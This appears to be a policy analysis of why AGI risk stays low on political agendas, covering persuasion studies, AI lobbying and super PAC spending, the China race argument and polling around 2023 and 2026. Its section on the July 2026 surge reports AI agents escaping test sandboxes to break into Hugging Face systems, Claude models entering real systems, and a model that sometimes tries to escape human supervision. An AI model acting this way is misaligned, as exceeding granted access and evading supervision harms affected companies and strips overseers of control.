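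Still, these were real offices handling their ordinary mail, and a comparable test on AGI risk would be easy to design. In 2021, advocates would have found it hard to find a true story about AI escaping human control, but now they can tell one about the break-in at Hugging Face. If stories still work as well as they did then, legislators should now be easier to reach, though perhaps more on cybersecurity than on extinction.

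### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Soares, compares an audience's survey answers before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and the researchers were able to match completed surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

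The median estimate of existential risk rose by 20 points, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the median could only move by a whole range. Most attendees (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Before the event, 93 percent of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96 percent did, a change of about two people. This is a ceiling effect, since only about six people were left to persuade. The share who strongly agreed had more room to grow, and it rose from 73 to 85 percent. However, nobody had to rank AI above any other issue.

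The people in this audience had chosen to attend. In a 2023 poll of American voters that the study cites, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second, and some may have left early because they found the talk unconvincing. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. There was no control group, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

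### When experts disagree in public

None of these experiments tested whether seeing experts disagree about AI makes people worry less. Such an effect could help explain AGI risk's low rank, because people who follow the news see some famous scientists warn of extinction and others call the idea absurd.

At Harvard, Kestin raised objections throughout the conversation, and the audience's estimates of the risk still rose. Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But they heard the objections from someone who was asking questions on behalf of others. Hearing two equally eminent scientists contradict each other might have a different effect. The ten self-described experts were the only group in which nobody's estimate rose, and two lowered theirs. Perhaps the experts took the objections more seriously, but two people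 are far too few to tell.

The closest research on climate change has mostly tested whether news of expert agreement raises concern, rather than whether news of disagreement lowers it, and van der Linden's and Kahan's camps still dispute the answer. Even if agreement does raise concern, disagreement might not lower it by as much, because people who already assume that experts argue about everything would learn nothing from it. Findings about climate messages have also proved fragile. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated tests of three highly cited strategies in five studies with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that they persuade people.

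Trippenbach and colleagues found that appeals to consensus on AI worked less well than plain statements of risk when the subject was jobs or children. If people respond only weakly to expert agreement, public disputes between experts may hurt campaigners less than they fear.

A direct test would need three groups. One would read that experts agree AGI could be catastrophic, another would read the same warning followed by a prominent sceptic's view, and the third would read nothing. Such a test would not cost much. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message experiments in Britain and the United States, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants.

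### Winning on jobs without touching AGI

If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that campaigns about jobs and children bring far more people into politics than campaigns about extinction, those people will ask for laws about jobs and children. Legislators could pass all of these laws without making a loss of control over AI any less likely.

| Policy | What it would do about jobs or children | What it would do about loss of control |
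|---|---|---|
| Retraining and limits on layoffs | Help some workers whose jobs AI takes over | Almost nothing |
| Age limits on chatbots | Keep some children out of harmful conversations | Almost nothing |
| Testing before release | Catch chatbots that encourage self-harm | Help if the tests also cover deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Independent audits | Check what companies claim about child safety | Help if auditors can examine systems still in development |
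| Liability | Compensate families and make companies more careful | Add some caution, though no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe |
| Whistleblower protection | Let staff report harm to children | Let staff report dangerous systems as well |

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the last four. They argue that an outcry over something like suicides linked to chatbots can lead to testing, audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, which governments can later use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually became one agenda. They call this a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans.

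Much would depend on the details of the law. An inspector who checks whether a chatbot comforts a suicidal teenager properly is not equipped to find out whether a system is hiding its abilities. A law that covers only consumer products would also miss systems that companies use internally and never sell, which may include some of the most dangerous ones. But an agency that already had the power to demand access to models, and the staff to examine them, could learn a new test much faster than Congress could create an agency.

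Campaigns over particular harms have so far seldom grown into anything wider, and a city can ban facial recognition without taking a position on AGI. An article from Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes protests over AI, including those against facial recognition, as scattered, local and focused on specific harms rather than larger systemic risks.

Some evidence suggests that economic worries reach policymakers more easily. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), which studied attention to AI policy in the United States, found that the public influences what policymakers discuss only when it talks about AI's economic side. This supports campaigning on jobs to get policymakers' attention, but it gives less reason to expect that the discussion will then move on to human survival.

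How much this matters depends on how many people each message would get to write to their representative and what those letters would achieve. Nobody has measured either, and Trippenbach and colleagues' test can't provide them. Suppose a message about jobs gets 60 of every 1,000 people to write and a message about extinction gets 20. The jobs campaign still does less to produce rules on AGI if a letter about jobs is less than a third as likely to lead to them as one about extinction.

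### The argument between advocates

Advocates who want to begin with everyday harms think warnings about extinction have already been tried. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement, and politicians will not take on a powerful industry until more voters care about AI. They call mobilising people around everyday harms necessary but not sufficient, because campaigners must then present each harm as a symptom of weak rules for the whole industry. They also caution people in AI safety against assuming that others will react as they did, because many of them are unusual in having joined the field after being moved by warnings of mass death.

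A ranking of messages can't justify the word "necessary", and ControlAI won over more than 100 British parliamentarians by talking to them directly about extinction.

Soares and others who would lead with extinction can reply that a slogan is a poor test of their argument, because most people find the idea strange at first and need time to hear it explained. The Harvard audience had an hour for this. Soares also thinks that mild requests make a warning of extinction sound insincere. Hoes and Gilardi's results also support his side, since they suggest that campaigners can warn of extinction without making the public care less about bias or jobs.

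But an hour's conversation is hard to offer to millions of voters, and most would not come. It is much easier to offer to a few hundred legislators, who can also ask for particular clauses in a bill. Both camps could therefore be right about different audiences, and an advocate might write about jobs in a leaflet for voters and discuss loss of control in a briefing for legislators.

Under that arrangement, voters who joined a campaign about layoffs may feel used when they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about superintelligence, and companies would be quick to tell them. Trippenbach and colleagues already expect the industry to dismiss campaigns over everyday harms as moral panic. People who care about present harms for their own sake may also refuse to let their cause be used to advance another. A union that wants limits on layoffs has little reason to hold out for audits of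 unreleased models if a senator offers to support the limits alone.

A better experiment would measure what people do after reading a message. Researchers could send letters about jobs to some randomly chosen districts and letters about extinction to others, then count how many residents contacted their representative and record which policies they asked for. If the residents who read about jobs asked only for retraining, advocates using the everyday-harms strategy would need a second campaign to draw attention to AGI. If many of them also asked for independent testing, the two camps would have much less reason to disagree.

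## Lobbying, campaign money and the race with China

Campaigners who want legislators to think about AGI compete for legislators' time with companies that employ far more lobbyists. Some critics think governments have done so little about AI mainly because firms with money at stake persuade officials to leave it alone. The theory of nondecision-making allows for this kind of influence, but there is little to study when nobody raises an issue. Lobbying and campaign spending leave records because American law requires lobbyists to report their clients and subjects, and political committees to report their donors and spending.

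### Who lobbies on AI

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres. Both authors work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists worked on these subjects at least once, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Because one lobbyist can have many clients, the paper also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings.

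Tanglis and O'Grady write that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their counts can't show that. The lobbyists also work on other issues, and the clients with the most AI lobbyists include Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the drug industry's trade group, which have little reason to lobby on superintelligence.

The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have hired the new lobbyists mostly because politicians had started to discuss AI. These lobbyists may well have stopped bills since then, but they can't explain why so few politicians talked about AGI before 2023.

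Lobbying spending rose again after the break-ins of July 2026. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent well under half that amount, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

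The subjects that companies list are more informative than their spending totals. A dominant subject in 2025 was whether federal law should override state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). This matters for AGI risk because some states have passed laws on the most advanced systems while Congress has not. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its best models, on safety oversight, and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill may be supporting or opposing it, and that spending alone doesn't show that a company got what it wanted.

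### Seven meetings to one in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Eighty-four were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count was published that November in *Byte by byte*, so it does not cover the whole year. It appears to be the source of the claim that industry had seven times as many Commission meetings on AI in 2023 as civil society did.

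The ratio is less striking by Brussels standards. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found that the next Commission held 16 percent of all its meetings with civil society. At that rate, civil society would have had about 15 of the 97 meetings on AI instead of 12. Industry's advantage in the AI meetings was therefore mostly the same advantage it has across all subjects.

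The documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained are better evidence of what companies wanted. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Microsoft asked member states to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models (general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT) that companies had not put on the market. The exemption would have covered systems that companies use only internally. Lobbying like this can weaken a law on AGI without mentioning AGI, because those systems may be among the most relevant to AGI risk.

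Negotiators severely weakened most of the EU AI Act's binding duties on general-purpose AI in December 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which attributes this to lobbying by technology companies. But France, Germany and Italy had also resisted rules on foundation models, and France hoped to build its own AI industry. The EU still passed the Act. Technology companies now spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that lobbying on AI alone reached $130 million in Washington in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, but both governments faced heavy lobbying and only the EU passed a broad AI law, so lobbying can't fully explain why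 Congress hasn't.

### Two super PAC networks

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterms, and both got most of their money from people who build or invest in AI. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

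| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
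| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Largest fight, over Alex Bores in New York | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Other counts are lower. Stan cites a tracker that found AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are higher, perhaps because they include state races and other costs.

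Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such expense was the $4.8 million that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her.

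The fight over Bores is just as hard to interpret. He co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. He lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress even though his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent $8 million without putting an opponent of regulation in the seat.

The money might work mainly as a threat. Sledge describes a model the cryptocurrency industry developed in 2024, in which a super PAC raises a huge fund and uses it to punish candidates who want stricter rules. Sacha Haworth, an industry critic who heads the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Spending records would not show whether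 a senator had dropped an AI bill after reading about Bores.

Other evidence suggests that the threat has weakened. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than AI money, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

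Opponents of regulation also need fewer allies than its supporters, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block one. Even a network that lost most of its competitive races could help stop a law on AGI, although by then the law would already be on the agenda.

### Money for the people who warn

Donors have also spent heavily to put AGI risk on the agenda. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation, traced much of the money to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly finance. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. By late 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional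 offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023 to study AI and biosecurity risks, and a Georgetown University technology centre $97 million over several years.

Critics thought this money would lead Congress to neglect present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also worried that the network would promote licences for advanced AI that only the largest companies could easily obtain. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden the largest companies, since smaller ones build less dangerous systems. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme does not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also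 that it valued a range of views.

One fellow, who had just left OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal later co-sponsored the bill to test AI systems for loss of control. The fellow may have influenced him, or Blumenthal may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about AI. His office said he makes his own decisions. Critics of corporate lobbying face the same difficulty when they infer influence from access, and it would be unfair to hold one side to a stricter standard.

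The criticism became harsher in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who said that the movement's ideas are sometimes misinterpreted because they are slightly strange. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges that people in the movement planned the summer's campaign for a slowdown. Much of its evidence consists of shared donors, former jobs and friendships, but people who had sincerely worked on the same problem for years would probably have such ties too.

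A more serious concern is that Moskovitz's fortune also supports many of the organisations that assess the danger. The Stanford Review says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so warnings that make its models seem powerful could increase the value of his shares. He says that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market.

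Politicians can reasonably want evidence from people with other funders, but funding does not always determine findings. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI later than most major forecasts do, which would not help a donor who wants to spread alarm.

### The argument from China

The race with China gives politicians a reason to resist limits on AI even if they believe the forecasts. Supporters of racing argue that whichever country first builds much more capable AI may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. They say that if America slows down alone, China will not, so the dangerous systems will still exist but a hostile dictatorship will control them. China might then use them to spy on or coerce the rest of the world, perhaps permanently. America would also lose its influence over the rules and the lead that might have let it pause for safety work at the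 critical moment.

The industry stands to gain from this argument. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, says it wants to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China", according to Tanglis and O'Grady. But the argument could be right, and many people who accept it have no financial stake in AI.

Opponents reply that it matters little who builds a system first if nobody can control it. They also argue that a race gives both countries a reason to skip safety work, and that independent audits or incident reports would barely delay American companies. America could also slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips, which would make it safer for America to slow down too. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has a commercial reason to oppose those restrictions.

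A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose America has a 90 percent chance of building AGI first if it races, and 60 percent if it slows down alone. If America races, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. If it slows down, the chance is 10 percent if America still wins and 20 percent if China does.

Chance of catastrophe if America slows down: (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 14%

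If America slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe therefore falls by six percentage points, but the chance that China leads and no catastrophe happens rises by 24 points, from 8 to 32 percent. On these numbers, America should slow down alone only if a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as Chinese leadership. People who expect a catastrophe to mean human extinction will easily accept that it would be, but those who expect a serious but survivable accident and fear a permanent dictatorship may not.

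If China slowed down as well, America could keep its 90 percent chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 10 percent, with almost no increase in the chance of Chinese leadership. That outcome depends largely on whether China would agree to slow down and whether each country could verify that the other had done so. The security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard.

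### What voters make of it

The China argument seems to persuade voters less than politicians. In September 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after pollsters reminded them of the risk from China. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Shor's summary, which gives no percentage for this result. "Immediate government action" is also vague and could include spending more to beat China.

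Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll from the same autumn, far more adults called human control of AI highly important than said that about competition with China. Neither result shows what voters would choose if a candidate told them that a particular safety law would let China overtake America. AI also ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance in Shor's polling, about level with crime, so a politician who cites China to oppose a law may lose few votes even if most voters disagree with that argument.

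### Why AI companies warn about AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This would be strange if their companies wanted to keep AGI risk off the agenda, and it differs from the conduct of tobacco companies, which did not ask governments to make lung cancer a priority.

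Some critics think the warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds very valuable. But thezvi objects that AI companies discourage their own staff from discussing existential risk, and that some employees have resigned to speak about it. This is fairly good evidence against a coordinated publicity campaign, but weaker evidence against the idea that executives like to issue warnings themselves, in words they control.

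Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In 2023 Altman did urge Congress to require licences for advanced AI. But Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", and OpenAI's president has since helped fund the super PAC network that wants light rules. A company planning to use strict regulation against its rivals would not usually pay to prevent it.

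Corporate Europe Observatory argues instead that talk of existential risk gave companies access to political leaders and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future, while distracting from the harm AI was already doing. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* contrasts the companies' public calls for regulation with their private resistance to it. This explanation fits Microsoft's requests to EU member states, and perhaps also the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. If it is right, the industry has kept binding rules, rather than AGI risk itself, off the agenda.

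Finally, many of these leaders may mean what they say but expect someone less careful to build AGI if they stop. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries, and it would explain why Anthropic warns of the danger, builds more powerful models and supports a group that wants stronger safeguards. No single explanation is likely to fit every company, or even everyone at OpenAI, where staff objected to how its president spent his own money.

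A warning is less convincing when it comes from someone who sells the product, whatever their motives. Officials who suspect that it is marketing may dismiss the danger. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election in November, instead repeated the warning of human extinction as an accusation against the "tech titans" themselves, who he said were building bunkers.

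## The surges of attention in 2023 and 2026

Warnings from inside AI companies helped push AGI risk into the news in 2023 and again in 2026. Both surges are rough natural experiments, because researchers can compare opinion and policy before and after a change in what people heard that no researcher arranged. If governments neglect AGI risk mainly because few people talk about it, the added discussion should have led to more laws. The comparison has no control group, though, since the news reached nearly everyone.

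### From an open letter to a race

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the one-sentence statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

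Governments reacted within months. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models.

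By early 2025 both governments were talking much more about competitiveness. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. At the next big summit, in Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance told other leaders that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

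Republican leaders in Congress then pushed for a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, which supporters later cut to five years (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July 2025, but many of the objections concerned child safety and copyright, and House leaders were trying to revive the idea by November. The first surge had produced two institutes and a presidential order that lasted 15 months, but no federal law on advanced AI.

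### From the July attack to the White House accord

The second surge began in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI agents got access to the open internet during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real systems during tests. When OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model in early September, it acknowledged that the model sometimes tries to escape human supervision. Portfolio's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) lists these events in its account of how calls for a slowdown grew louder.

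On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing with people's lives. *Trump nu crede că AI amenință omenirea* (Dima, 2026) also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, as saying he worried that nobody was ready for rapid and continuing growth in machine intelligence. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

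Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent auditors to have the same access as employees, and common safety rules across the industry and between countries. Altman said OpenAI was ready to admit independent evaluators, and he postponed the company's stock-market listing. According to Portfolio, what was new was that company heads themselves were asking for a slowdown. Some of them had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but it only named a danger, while Amodei's proposal could cost his own company money.

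Political leaders took opposite views. Asked whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction, Trump said he was not at all worried and that his real fear was losing the race to China. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September.

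On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to safety principles that include working with independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary and, Reuters notes, specifies no consequences for a company that does not comply. Trump also signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

The order of events gives some idea of what raised attention. Hungarians searched more for "Hugging Face" in August and September, but Portfolio found no notable interest in Amodei or Altman before September. The burst of bipartisan activity in Congress also followed the September warnings, not the July attack. Most people may have needed an industry insider to explain what the attack meant. But the warnings might have had much less effect if an AI agent had not just broken into another company.

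### How far attention rose

By 20 September, 69 percent of American adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The subject had a large audience, though fewer than one in ten members of Congress had discussed it by the summer.

Search data are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September. This means at least 51 times as many searches, but the article does not give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 20 searches a day to 1,020 or from 20,000 to more than a million. In Hungary, searches for Amodei and Altman barely showed on a chart that also included chatbot names,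 which were searched far more often.

Trump's use of "super intelligence" as a new name for AI has also made the phrase a poor measure of attention to AGI risk. Counts of the phrase in speeches or news stories will now mix warnings about machines beyond human control with ordinary references to AI. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* found that American searches for it roughly tripled at one point after his order, then settled, with no matching rise worldwide.

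There seems to be no published count of news coverage or congressional speeches that spans both surges.

### What happened to concern

Pollsters have asked some questions often enough to compare the two surges. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation in a May 2023 poll, taken between the open letter and the extinction statement. In a poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters describes this as roughly the same share as in August 2025, even though the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings came in between.

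Reuters compares voters with voters. Government Technology gives the August 2025 figure as 58 percent, but that was the share of all adults, so comparing it with the Reuters figure for voters would show a misleading rise.

In the same two polls, the share who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49 to 57 percent. So the flat result on humanity's future is probably not just due to the polls being too crude to detect changes in opinion.

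| Question | 2023 | Between the surges | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could threaten civilisation (2023) or humankind's future (later) | 61% of adults (May) | 58% of adults (August 2025) | 62% of registered voters (October) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% of adults | 36% of adults (late 2024) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% of adults | 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
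| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% of adults | 31% (2025) | 39% |

Responses to the other questions were less steady. In 2023, YouGov surveyed more than 20,000 Americans and found that 46 percent were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 this had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good also fell and then recovered.

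Some of the recovery began before the events of 2026. YouGov had already reported that fear of extinction was higher than in March 2025. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Comparing only late 2024 with late 2026 would therefore overstate how much the Hugging Face attack contributed to the rise.

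Pew Research Center (2026) recorded the largest jump. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it has hardly moved since. A popular product and a year of warnings seem to have caused the rise. Pew's latest survey was in June 2026, too early to show the effect of the second surge.

Views of AI risk depend more on party than they did in 2023. In the May 2023 poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60 percent of Biden's voters, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. In late September 2026,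 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A steady national figure could therefore hide rising concern among Democrats and falling concern among Republicans.

There is less polling to compare outside the United States. The Politico poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and in every country more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but it has no earlier results to show whether that share had changed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that worry was also growing in Britain in the week of the warnings.

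### Why concern can stay flat while attention jumps

The Reuters/Ipsos question, like Quinnipiac's, asks only what AI *could* do. If Coxon's resignation raised a voter's estimate of the chance of disaster from 2 to 30 percent, the voter could answer yes both before and after, and the poll would record no change. YouGov asks how concerned people are. Answers to that question can shift more easily, which may be why YouGov's figures have moved more.

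Most people who were willing to believe in the danger seem to have believed in it already. They also seem to have already wanted AI developed cautiously. In September 2026, 73 percent of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 percent chose staying ahead. Nine months earlier, about 8 in 10 voters had told Fox News that they preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The questions were worded differently, but there is no sign that the incidents created the demand for caution.

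The news may have changed how much the subject matters to voters. An earlier poll, described by Gizmodo, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen faster than any other issue over the past year. In September, David Shor's polling ranked it 22nd of 39. If the two rankings come from the same series, which seems likely, AI climbed seven places, though only to the middle of the list, while the share of voters who thought it could endanger humanity barely moved.

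Most voters who rank AI high seem to do so for reasons other than extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the surge. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who gave AI high priority therefore did not think extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

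### The war, prices and a scandal at Nvidia

The September warnings came in the last weeks of an election campaign. According to the Cato Institute, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's ratings of 11 issues, while AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of only climate change. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, less than 1 percent of respondents called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

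Congress was mostly away and could do little in response. The House was in recess until November, so members campaigning at home in late September could not vote on the issues they were hearing about. They would have heard a lot about AI and even more about prices.

When members came back, AI chip sales to China took up their time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in both parties for tighter limits on these sales. Records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped as of May.

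A hearing on whether a company let chips reach China is about who gets powerful AI, so it gives lawmakers little reason to ask whether anyone can control the technology. Chip limits are still relevant to AGI risk because they could slow China's AI development.

### What governments have done since the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and began to organise before taking control. Whitesides and Beyer, both Democrats, and Moran, a Republican, will chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to quickly identify the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but the request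 is not legally binding.

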